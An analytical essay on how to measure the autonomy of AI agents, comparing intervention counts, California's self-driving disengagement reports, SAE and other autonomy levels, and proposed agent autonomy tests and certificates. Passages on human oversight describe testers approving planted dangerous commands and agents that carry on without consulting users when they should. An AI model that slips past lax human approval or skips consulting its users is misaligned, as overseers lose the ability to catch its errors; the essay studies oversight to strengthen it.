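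Another way is to give the user a second task and measure how much of it they complete. Olsen and Goodrich describe an experiment by Crandall in which people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot. They did far more arithmetic when the robot handled more of the driving. In *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multi-Tasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues used this idea to develop a method for finding the largest team of robots that one person can manage.

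OpenAI publishes how many of its researchers run four or more agents at the same time, which resembles a fan-out figure for AI agents. The number is rising. But the count of agents includes subagents that the researchers did not start themselves, and it has no performance threshold, so a researcher with four agents running may have two that are stuck.

### California's disengagement reports

Self-driving cars provide the longest public test of an intervention count. From 2014 until 2026, California required companies that tested autonomous vehicles on its public roads to report their autonomous miles and "disengagements" each year. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as the autonomous mode shutting off because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. For each one,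 the company had to report the type of road, who or what initiated it, and the circumstances in plain language.

Every year, the press and campaigners published a simple ranking by miles per disengagement. The table below takes its 2019 figures from Claims Journal (2020), its 2023 figures from The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024), and its 2025 figures from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* by Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group.

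| Company | 2019 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 13,219 | 17,311 | 19,234 |
| Zoox | about 1,700 | 177,602 | 60,682 |
| Cruise | 12,221 | no disengagements reported | – |
| Nuro | – | – | 646 |

Zoox's miles per disengagement rose about a hundredfold in four years and then fell by two thirds. The 2023 value comes from only four disengagements in 710,409 miles, and one more disengagement would have reduced it to about 142,000. The rate is very uncertain when a company has so few disengagements.

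Waymo's figure, which rose by less than half in six years, is more revealing. Over the same period, Waymo grew from a small service in suburban Phoenix, usually with a safety driver in the car, to more than a million passenger trips a month in California, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Those trips did not affect the ranking, because companies had to report disengagements only for testing. Some testing was left out too. The 2023 value is Waymo's miles with a safety driver divided by its 212 disengagements, which excludes nearly 1.2 million test miles with nobody at the wheel. The measure therefore left out the driving in which the cars were most independent.

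The companies disliked the reports. Claims Journal quotes Waymo as saying that the metric gave no "relevant insights" into its system's capabilities, and Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt as calling it a "myth" that disengagements show whether a vehicle is ready for commercial use. Cruise tested in San Francisco, where drivers have to step in more often than on a quiet highway. Chris Urmson, the head of Aurora, argued that the quality of the miles matters more than the disengagement rate. He also argued that the measure puts pressure on safety drivers, who may hesitate to take over if they know it will hurt the company's figures. This last objection seems the most serious to me, because a measure of safety should not discourage people from preventing accidents.

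Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies self-driving cars, reached a similar conclusion from outside the industry. In Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California’s self-driving car reports*, he calls comparisons between companies "worse than meaningless" because a company could improve its score by driving easy freeway miles in California and doing its real testing elsewhere. Tesla's 2019 report listed no disengagements, but that means little because it covered only one 12-mile trip.

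Companies also had some freedom to decide what to report. When a safety driver takes over, the company can replay the situation in simulation and may find that the car would have coped. The Robot Report notes that some companies would report such a case and others would not. Cruise reported no disengagements for 2023, the year one of its driverless cars dragged a pedestrian 20 feet and the state suspended its permits.

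But the companies were not entirely consistent. About a year after Vogt's "myth" remark, Cruise announced in a blog post quoted by The Robot Report that it had averaged 28,520 miles per disengagement in 2020. Jim McPherson, a transport lawyer, told Claims Journal that some of the objections were valid but others seemed "disingenuous", because the companies could have explained each disengagement more fully.

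California dropped the requirement on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", partly because they mixed failures with routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies must now report a test driver's takeover only when it follows a system failure, meaning a malfunction that stops the system from reliably doing its share of the driving.

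The new rules also cover events that don't require anyone to take over. Companies that test vehicles must report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) defines hard braking as a drop in speed of at least 3 metres per second, with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. Companies must also report each time a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until a person drives or retrieves it, and how many minutes it was stopped. Most of these requirements apply to commercial services as well as tests. The rules bring California closer to Olsen and Goodrich's approach, because companies must report when performance becomes unacceptable, whether or not a safety driver was there to react.

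### Interventions in the work of AI agents

Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Anthropic found that the agent's success rate on the staff's most challenging tasks doubled over the same months. We would expect both changes if the agent needed less help. But the average per session could also fall if people split their work into more, shorter sessions, so a count per task would be stronger evidence.

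The public's use of Claude Code is harder to interpret. Experienced users use full auto-approve in about twice the share of sessions that new users do, which suggests they supervise less. But they also interrupt more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. New users approve actions one by one and can reject a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

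Longer turns could produce part of the same pattern. If every action had a 1% chance of prompting an interruption, a turn of five actions would end in an interruption about 5% of the time and a turn of 12 actions about 11% of the time, even though the user was equally watchful in both. Comparisons of interruption rates should therefore include the rate per action as well as per turn.

Anthropic's data from other companies' agents show less human involvement in harder work. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. Anthropic also suspects that complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users, who allow more independence. These percentages are shares of tool calls, not tasks, so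 agents that make many calls affect them more. Anthropic can't see whether a person reviews the finished work later.

A count of interventions leaves out the times when an agent hands control back by itself. On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than its users interrupt it. For self-driving cars, California's definition of a disengagement covered both takeovers by the driver and handovers by the car. In 2023, Waymo attributed 191 disengagements to its safety drivers and 21 to the vehicle's system.

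Not every interruption means that the agent has done something wrong. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 7% of cases the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements.

OpenAI's figures for its researchers cover whole tasks, grouped by how long a person would need to do them. The finding that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved an intervention leaves out failed tasks and those whose outcome was uncertain. The 46% that OpenAI reported in November for two-to-four-hour tasks is an unaided completion rate, so failures lower it. The two measures can differ widely for the same work. If 70 out of 100 tasks succeed and 40 of those involve an intervention, people helped with 57% of the successes, and the unaided completion rate is 30%.

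An unaided completion rate has the advantage of including a performance threshold, because an agent that works without help but gets the wrong answer receives no credit. The rate can still understate what the agent could do alone, since a researcher may offer a suggestion to an agent that was about to succeed anyway, just as a cautious safety driver may take over from a car that would have continued safely. With a software agent, researchers can often check this by restoring the files to their earlier state and running the agent again without the suggestion.

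### Why people may not step in

Users can intervene rarely because they have good reason to trust the agent or because they aren't paying attention, and there is now good evidence of inattention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests, though they reject 39% of the plans it presents. The 97% alone is weak evidence of inattention, since most of the commands were probably harmless. So Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

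The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests. Someone counting interventions would have concluded that the agent was becoming more trustworthy. Some of the decline may be a selection effect, since people who click quickly see more requests. The testers also had no stake in the code, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with its classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But even if people are several times more careful with their own projects, they would still miss many dangerous actions.

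Easy work also keeps interventions low. Users interrupt Claude Code more often on complex tasks, so the overall interruption rate depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose users interrupt 2% of simple turns and 10% of complex ones. If the share of simple turns rises from 50% to 90%, the overall rate drops from 6% to 2.8%, even if neither the agent nor how people supervise it changes.

Sometimes a person has little or no opportunity to intervene. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, so the user can't refuse an action in advance and has to be watching to stop a mistake. According to Anthropic, the self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and its staff review the finished code in the morning. If nobody is watching overnight, the agents will run until morning without an intervention, however badly they work.

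## What do the levels for vehicles and robots measure instead?

How often a person steps in depends partly on whether anyone is in a position to do so. Engineers who work on vehicles and robots often describe the person's role directly, using a scale of autonomy levels. Each level is defined by which functions the machine performs and which the person keeps.

SAE International, an engineering association, defines the best-known levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard that engineers usually call J3016. The first version, from 2014, took most of its scheme from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and added a sixth level for full automation.

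### The six levels of driving automation

J3016 covers the part of driving that happens in real time, such as steering, braking, watching for hazards and deciding when to overtake, but not choosing the destination or departure time. Three questions determine nearly every level: who steers and controls the speed, who watches the road and responds, and who takes over when something fails. The conditions in which the system can operate only distinguish Level 4 from Level 5.

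| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Taking over after a failure | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | – |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional | System | System | Person, when asked | Limited |
| 4: High | System | System | System | Limited |
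| 5: Full | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, even in a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, because a momentary intervention doesn't relieve the driver of any part of the job. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front while the driver steers, is Level 1. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed at the same time, for example on a motorway. It recognises only some of what happens on the road, so the driver has to keep watching and correct it.

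The driver can stop watching at Level 3. SAE International's example is a system that does all the driving in slow freeway traffic. If it reaches a crash scene it can't handle, it alerts the person in the driver's seat, who must be awake and ready to take over. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over. If a part fails, the system brings the car to a safe stop by itself, perhaps on the shoulder with the hazard lights on, and the passenger can stay asleep.

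The difference between Levels 3 and 4 is whether the system can always pull over safely without a person's help. A system that can do so in most situations but sometimes needs a person is still at Level 3.

The person's authority over the car also changes at Level 4. Below Level 4, an engaged system has to give up control as soon as its user asks, but systems at Levels 4 and 5 may delay. A car in a tight curve may hand over control gradually, and one in a fast convoy with small gaps may leave the convoy first, because a human might not be able to drive safely in it. Some Level 4 vehicles have no controls for a driver.

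### Where the system can operate

SAE International calls the conditions in which a system is designed to work its operational design domain. These can include the area, the type of road, the weather, the time of day and the speed. One of its examples is a vehicle that drives only within a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a truck that carries parts from a port to a distribution centre 30 miles away, only by day and along specified roads.

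A Level 5 system has no such limits. It must be able to drive anywhere in its region that a typically skilled human could reasonably drive, though it may stop for a flood or a white-out snowstorm, as a human would. It still counts as Level 5 if its maker keeps it out of Canada and Mexico for purely legal reasons.

Each step up to Level 4 gives the system more of the driving. A Level 4 system already does all of it, so Level 5 only extends the conditions under which the system can drive. SAE International acknowledges that the division of work and the operating conditions are independent, and that it merged them into one set of levels for simplicity. An accurate description of a system needs both its level and its operational design domain.

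### Why a short trip can have a higher level than a long one

None of the six levels is defined by how long or how far a vehicle drives. A Level 2 system might steer a car and control its speed for 300 miles of motorway over five hours, but the driver has to watch the road the whole time. A driverless airport shuttle might take only three minutes to cover a mile on an enclosed track, yet SAE International puts shuttles of this kind at Level 4 and notes that they have existed for decades.

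The car's level would stay the same even if its driver never touched the wheel in those five hours. A driver who fails to watch the road is still the driver under J3016. Counting interventions would make the trip look highly autonomous, and measuring neglect tolerance might too.

J3016 requires automation to be "sustained", a word SAE International defines by events rather than duration. The system has to keep doing its part of the driving both between events, such as another car pulling in, and while responding to them. Conventional cruise control doesn't qualify because it holds a set speed regardless of traffic, so a car could use it for three hours and remain at Level 0. The closest J3016 comes to a minimum duration is for Level 3, where the system has to keep driving for "at least several seconds" after it asks a person to take over, so that the person has time to react.

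A higher level also doesn't mean a system is more capable. The shuttle can reach Level 4 with fairly simple technology because barriers keep everything else off its track. SAE International says a Level 3 system for open roads, with mixed traffic and bad weather, is considerably harder to build.

### A level describes the design

SAE International states that manufacturers assign levels according to what they designed a system to do, and that no complete set of tests could verify the assignment. Nobody can therefore establish a system's level just by watching it drive. A Level 3 system remains at Level 3 if its user falls asleep, although nobody is ready to take over. A Level 4 car also remains at Level 4 while its maker tests it with a safety driver, as companies did in the tests covered by California's disengagement reports.

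J3016 levels are thus closest to autonomy in Feng and colleagues' sense, which also concerns the design, and they provide little information about exercised autonomy. They are useful for instructing drivers, who need to know in advance whether to keep watching. They are much less useful as evidence about a particular trip or about whether a manufacturer has described its product correctly. J3016 is a classification and imposes no requirements, so a level doesn't certify that a vehicle is safe.

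A car can also have a high level and still need a lot of human help. Suppose a Level 4 car stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A person in a control room looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to go on. SAE International calls this remote assistance and doesn't count it as driving, because the car still does all the steering, braking and watching. Remote assistance can even include giving the car a revised goal. A car that needs this help ten times per trip has the same level as one that needs it once a year, though the second depends on people much less. A count of requests for help would be more informative here than the level.

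### Why the standard avoids the word "autonomous"

SAE International deliberately leaves "autonomous" out of its terminology, partly because people use the word inconsistently. Researchers in robotics and AI used it for systems with both the ability and the authority to make decisions independently, but over time people began to use it for anything automated. Some people now apply it only to Level 5, others apply it to every level, and some US state laws apply it to roughly Level 3 and above.

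Calling a vehicle autonomous also obscures whether it depends on outside help. SAE International would call a vehicle that needs data from other vehicles or from a control centre "cooperative", even if nobody on board does any driving. Finally, autonomy in law means the capacity for self-government, and even the most advanced driving systems follow algorithms and obey their users' commands. This legal objection relies on a stronger sense of autonomy, close to the philosophical one, than engineers usually intend. The objection about outside help applies even to the engineers' sense, because a vehicle can drive without its passengers' help and still depend on a control centre.

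SAE International also calls its levels "nominal", meaning that the numbers name categories, like bus route numbers, and don't rank them. Level 4 is not meant to be better or more sophisticated than Level 3, or to come later. SAE doesn't allow fractions such as Level 2.5, because they would make it unclear who is responsible for what.

That denial is only partly convincing. The levels don't rank vehicles by quality, but from Level 0 to Level 4 they do order them by how much of the driving the system takes on. SAE International itself says the distinctions provide "a step-wise progression through the levels". But the steps aren't equal. Going from Level 1 to Level 2 adds control of the steering or the speed, while going from Level 2 to Level 3 frees the driver from watching the road, so it would make no sense to average the levels of a company's cars or to say that a Level 4 car is twice as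 autonomous as a Level 2 one.

### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Levels of this kind are much older than self-driving cars. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control underwater vehicles from a distance, especially their mechanical arms and sensors. An operator can control every motion of an arm by hand, or set a goal and supervise a computer that moves the arm. Sheridan and Verplank described ten ways to divide a decision between the operator and the computer. The table paraphrases the version of their list that became standard.

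| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and does everything |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options down to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
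| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

This scale describes who has authority over a decision, whereas J3016 describes who does which part of a task. Running time would not distinguish a computer that works for an hour at Level 7 from one that works for an hour at Level 9, but only the one at Level 7 reliably tells its operator what it did.

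Time is a factor only at Level 6, where the person has a limited period to veto a plan. The scale doesn't specify how long that period should be, so Level 6 covers both an operator who has an hour to check the plan properly and one who has five seconds and may not finish reading it.

The scale also measures different things at different levels. Levels 2 to 4 concern the advice the person gets, Levels 5 and 6 concern who makes the final decision, and Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the computer reports afterwards. A real system may not fit a single level. An underwater vehicle that adjusts its depth without asking but waits for approval before cutting a cable is at Level 7 or above for depth and at Level 5 for cutting.

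### Separate levels for four stages

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) dealt with part of this problem in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* by dividing a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage gets its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system has four ratings.

The collision-avoidance system on an airliner shows how this works:

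- **Gathering information.** The system continually queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and receives their altitudes, without the pilots having to do anything. This stage is almost fully automatic.
- **Analysing it.** The system estimates how close each aircraft will come and how soon. This is also almost fully automatic.
- **Choosing an action.** If a collision looks likely, the system tells the pilots to climb or descend. It gives them one instruction, which is Level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.
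- **Acting.** On most airliners, the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves, so this stage is manual.

Some newer airliners let the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, which sharply raises the rating for acting but leaves the ratings for gathering and analysing information unchanged. A single level for the whole system would have to be a compromise between the four ratings, and it wouldn't show which stage had changed. The system's running time would be the same in both cases, because the system monitors the surrounding traffic for the entire flight.

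Even the four ratings can understate how much influence a system has over a decision. A collision warning is rated level 4, which describes a suggestion that the person is free to ignore, but airlines train their pilots to follow the warning at once unless doing so would be dangerous.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help designers decide what to automate and how far. They advised designers to consider first the effects on the operator, including workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then the system's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Under this approach, a high level of automation isn't a goal in itself, and a designer might automate information gathering almost completely but leave a dangerous choice to a person.

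### ALFUS

The US standards institute NIST led the development of Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), a framework for robots. Unlike J3016's levels and the four-stage model, ALFUS scores the difficulty of the work separately. It has three axes. Human independence is how little the robot relies on people. Mission complexity includes the number of subtasks and how much they depend on one another. Environmental complexity covers the terrain, obstacles, moving objects and other conditions the robot has to deal with.

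*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) quotes NIST's 2005 definition of a fully autonomous system as one "expected to accomplish its mission, within a defined scope, without human intervention". The airport shuttle meets that definition because its defined scope is one enclosed track. A system can therefore be fully autonomous at a very easy job, and the other two axes are needed to show how easy the job is.

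The following scores out of ten are invented, but they show how the axes separate three robots:

| Robot | Human independence | Mission complexity | Environmental complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse cart on a fixed route | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Drone that surveys a farm | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Search robot that a rescuer steers through a collapsed building | 2 | 6 | 9 |

The cart might run all night without anyone stepping in, while the search robot might need a new command every few seconds. Ranking them by running time would put the cart far ahead. Under ALFUS, the cart would still score higher on independence, but the search robot would score much higher on the difficulty of its task and its environment. The environment needs its own score because engineers who recorded only the neglect time of Olsen and Goodrich's robot could easily conclude that the robot had improved when the field just had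 fewer trees.

ALFUS scores are difficult to assign. A staircase is a minor obstacle for a robot with legs but impassable for one with wheels, so the same building can be simple or complex depending on the robot. Assessors also have to decide what counts as a subtask. Two assessors could disagree about a robot's mission complexity in a way they couldn't about its running time.

### The case against levels

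*Metrics, Schmetrics!*, a 2002 paper by Bruce Clough of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, discusses how to determine the autonomy of an unmanned aircraft. It distinguishes an automatic system, which does exactly what its program specifies, from an autonomous one, which has choices to make. Clough's team had orders to produce a metric, and they produced a chart of levels from 0 to 10, with separate descriptions for observing, orienting, deciding and acting. These roughly match the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues. Despite its title, the paper is better evidence against a crude scale than against levels in general.

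The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended in its 2012 report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* that the Pentagon stop relying on levels of autonomy. It considered them unhelpful because they direct attention to the computer instead of to how the computer and its operators work together. It also recommended that designers state explicitly which mental tasks belong to people and which to machines. That division can change during a mission. A drone might fly itself to an area without supervision and then need close attention from its operators there, so no single level would describe the whole flight.

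Bradshaw and colleagues wrote their paper in response to the board's report. The myths they list include the ideas that autonomy has a single dimension and that it comes in clearly separated levels. If self-sufficiency and self-directedness can vary independently, no single scale can rank every machine. The early Mars rovers would rank higher on a scale of self-sufficiency than on one of self-directedness.

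Defenders of J3016 can answer much of this criticism. SAE International rates each driving function separately, attaches operating conditions to the rating, and says that the levels aren't a ranking. The levels are meant only to make clear what the driver has to do and to give lawmakers and engineers a common vocabulary. Drivers need to know, for example, whether they must keep watching the road or may stop watching as long as they stay awake. A finer scale with several dimensions might be more accurate but leave them less sure which of the two applied.

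An objection that is harder to answer is that higher levels can give people false expectations. Bradshaw and colleagues also count as myths the ideas that full autonomy removes the need for people to collaborate with machines, that more autonomous machines simply substitute for people, and that full autonomy is always desirable. A numbered scale encourages these ideas because each step seems to move work from the person to the machine until the person has none left. In *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) argue that automation does not reduce the need for staff and training, because operators take on the extra work of monitoring it.

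Under J3016, the driver of a Level 2 car no longer has to steer continuously, but has to supervise the system, decide when it is appropriate to use it, and take over immediately when it makes a mistake, none of which the driver of an ordinary car has to do. Parasuraman and colleagues had already noted that automation in general changes human activity and doesn't merely replace it. So not all the creators of levels thought that automation simply replaces what people do, even if a scale can encourage that view.

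Some researchers also doubt that levels predict how operators behave. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes a special journal issue on human-automation interaction that opened with a critique by the engineer David Kaber. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that researchers should spend less time on constrained, artificial situations. This criticism applies most strongly to using a level to forecast an operator's workload or attention. A level can still be a correct statement of who is supposed to do what, even if people don't always do it.

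### Functions, conditions and machines

The frameworks and their critics all tie autonomy to a function in a context, so one machine can have different degrees of autonomy across its functions and contexts. J3016 assigns a level to a function under stated conditions. Parasuraman and colleagues give a system four ratings, and ALFUS scores the mission and the environment alongside the robot's independence. The Defense Science Board wanted to divide up the mental tasks in each phase of a mission. Cihon and colleagues, who reviewed levels in several industries, found that those for medical robots and aviation also depend on the environment, task difficulty and the amount of human oversight.

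SAE International gives the example of a single car with adaptive cruise control at Level 1, motorway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam system at Level 3 and valet parking at Level 4. How autonomous the car is depends on which of these is switched on. Suppose its owner uses the motorway assistance for four hours, then gets out and lets the car park itself, which takes three minutes and needs no driver. Almost 99% of the automated driving time would come from the function that needed a driver to watch the road throughout.

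## How have levels of autonomy been applied to AI agents?

The levels for cars divide driving functions, such as steering and watching the road, between the driver and the car. The same AI agent might book a flight and repair software, so no fixed list of functions covers its work. Researchers have mostly based levels for agents on the user's involvement instead, because every agent has a user, whatever the task.

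### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues name each of their five levels after the user's role. They illustrate the levels with a single agent that has the same model, tools and computer throughout. At each level, the user asks it for help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
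|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summarises reports and completes code while the user does the research | Plans the work, and starts or approves every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads reports while the user analyses data | Edits the plan and the agent's work, and can take over at any point |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the research, and asks which areas to explore further | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but can't take over |
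| 4 | Approver | Does the research, and asks only for passwords and approvals | Approves or rejects, and can say in advance which actions need approval |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report and finds a way around any obstacle | Reads the activity log and can shut the agent down |

The difference between Levels 3 and 4 can be as small as the wording of a question. Before writing the report, the Level 3 agent might ask what the user would like it to contain, while the Level 4 agent might choose a casual document with bullet points and ask the user to approve it. Both agents stop once, so a count of interventions would be the same for both, but the user decides much more at Level 3.

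Feng and colleagues also rated real products as they stood in June 2025, putting Microsoft Copilot at Level 1, OpenAI's Operator at Level 2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at Level 3 and the coding agent Devin at Level 4. Their examples of Level 5 are research systems. They think the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, and they don't present it as the goal. The exceptions they suggest are work so complex that a user's help would introduce errors, and closed environments where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world.

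Claude Code is harder to assign to a single level. The approvals it needs in Manual mode are a Level 1 control, but it also plans most of the work, as a Level 3 agent does, and the programmer can edit the same files at any time, as at Level 2. Each of the five roles covers several things at once, including who plans, who can change the work and who approves it, and a product can combine these in ways that match none of the roles.

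The roles also describe how the design expects users to behave, and users may behave differently. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers may lose interest and approve everything. That seems to have happened in Anthropic's coding study, where only 13.6% of the testers refused a clearly dangerous command. An agent designed for an approver may have a user who neither checks its requests nor observes its work.

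### Is autonomy separate from capability?

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision that developers can make separately from the agent's capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user at regular intervals, or let a weak one work alone on simple, well-defined tasks.

An earlier scheme from Google DeepMind connects the two more closely. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, describes six levels of autonomy: "No AI", then AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert and, when fully autonomous, an agent. These names refer to the AI's role, so a "consultant" is an AI that helps when a person calls on it, whereas Feng and colleagues use the word for a person who advises an AI.

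Morris and colleagues argue that progress in capability "unlocks" the higher levels, though people may still prefer a lower one for a particular task. Feng and colleagues reply that powerful models are useful at every level, including in a Level 1 assistant.

The two positions are compatible in most cases. Under both, a developer can restrict a capable agent. They differ over whether a developer can give a weak agent a high level of autonomy, and the answer depends on whether autonomy requires the agent to do the work well or only to do it alone. The design determines how much an agent does alone, so a developer can remove every approval request from an unreliable one, but its work on a hard task will probably be useless.

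### Testing an agent with help available

Most capability tests, including METR's, give the agent no human help. Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a user stands by to help. The user can be a person or another AI. The procedure has three steps:

1. The tester chooses a success threshold, T, and runs the agent on a set of tasks without any help. If the agent reaches T on all of them, it is at Level 5.
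2. If it falls short, the agent tries again with the kind of help a Level 4 user gives, such as approvals. Each further round adds the involvement typical of the next level down, until the agent reaches T.
3. The tester reads the log of the user's involvement in the successful round and assigns the matching level.

Suppose the threshold T is 80%, and an agent succeeds 55% of the time alone, 72% with approvals and passwords, and 86% when the user also gives advice. The agent would be at Level 3. With a threshold of 70%, the same agent would be at Level 4, and on easier tasks it might reach Level 5. The level therefore depends on the tasks and the threshold as well as the agent. The procedure is also expensive, because placing an agent at Level 1 takes five rounds. The tester can save money by starting at the level they expect and then moving up or down.

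This test doesn't fit well with the claim that autonomy is a design decision. If a developer installs a better model and changes nothing else, the agent may start to pass every task alone. The test would then move it from Level 3 to Level 5, even if it still consults its user just as often in normal use. Feng and colleagues say they want to measure how much involvement the agent *requests*, but their procedure finds the minimum it *needs*. The two can differ, since an agent may request unnecessary help or fail to request help it needs. A tester would learn more by recording both than by recording only the level.

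### Autonomy certificates

The same gap is a problem for the certificates that Feng and colleagues propose. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", with evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The autonomy case is based on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. An outside body, such as the UK AI Security Institute or METR, would run its own private tests and then issue the certificate or ask for changes.

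An assisted evaluation can't provide all the evidence for such a certificate. An agent that fails without advice won't necessarily stop and ask for it, and may carry on alone and do the job badly. To certify that an agent stays at Level 3, the outside body would also have to look for situations in which the agent should consult its user but doesn't.

Certificates would also need frequent renewal. Feng and colleagues say a new tool or environment could invalidate a certificate, though a small change might need only a quick review. Developers of commercial agents often change the model and the tools, and users can switch between permission modes in seconds. A certificate for Claude Code would presumably have to cover its most permissive mode, so a cautious user would learn little from it about the mode they use.

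Still, Feng and colleagues make a good case for considering levels of autonomy when assessing risk. In their safety frameworks, companies often consider whether a model can complete a dangerous task autonomously, such as earning its own revenue. One agent might do this alone, while another needs its user to click "approve" once. A pass-or-fail test would flag only the first agent, although both pose similar risks.

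### Scoring the code without running it

Running an agent to find its autonomy level costs money, and the agent may do damage during the test. Cihon and colleagues avoid both problems by reading the code around the model. They define autonomy as the ability to carry out decisions without human oversight, and score it on two attributes of impact (actions and environment) and three of oversight. They developed the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building systems of one or more agents.

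| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preset tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Runs in a container that protects the host computer | Access to the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of interactions | Flexible, with a maximum length | Flexible, with no maximum |
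| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboard or explanations for the user | Logs | No logs |

Most of the scores come from particular settings. For example, a developer can set AutoGen's human_input_mode parameter to ALWAYS, TERMINATE or NEVER, which correspond to the three scores for the human in the loop. An application gets the higher score for orchestration if the developer hasn't set a maximum number of rounds, and the higher score for environment if the developer has turned off the container.

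Three researchers scored ten applications in this way and reached a consensus. Eight of the ten got the higher score for actions, and seven got it for the human in the loop. Langflow, a tool for building agents, got the higher score on everything except observability. GPT-Academic matched Langflow on actions, environment and orchestration but always consults its user, a difference that a single overall level would not show.

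To check how consistent the researchers were, Cihon and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed rate of agreement, and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The overall kappa was 0.64, which corresponds to 82% agreement if chance alone would produce 50%. Kappa was highest for orchestration, at 0.67, and only 0.30 for actions, which corresponds to 65% agreement under the same assumption. Actions were hard to score because developers can add their own tools or combine AutoGen with other frameworks, so the standard settings don't show everything an agent can do.

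Most of the applications in the pilot kept AutoGen's default settings, though one, Composio, consistently ran code outside the protective container. A framework's developers can therefore raise or lower the autonomy of many products by changing one default, much as Anthropic did when it made Auto the default mode in Claude Code.

Unlike Feng and colleagues, Cihon and colleagues count impact as part of autonomy. They would give the unsupervised calculator agent the higher score for never consulting its user, but a lower one for its actions. Feng and colleagues would call the range of actions "agency" and keep it separate from autonomy. The broader score seems more useful for assessing risk, as long as the five attributes are kept separate.

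Code inspection can't show what happens once the agent is running. The score stays the same if the developer replaces the model with one that asks many more questions, or if the user approves everything without reading it. Even the ALWAYS setting can mislead, because a developer can add an automatic reply that lets the agent continue if the user doesn't answer in time. The code may also show that the agent needs approval but not how much each approval covers. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They think the answer might depend on which actions require approval.

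### One person with many agents

Systems with several agents create a further problem. In AutoGen, one agent can talk to the user while it runs many subagents that never do. A search of the code would find a human in the loop, even though most of the work happens without one. Dream Team, one of the ten applications, has one subagent that requires human input, but the subagents that do the work require none.

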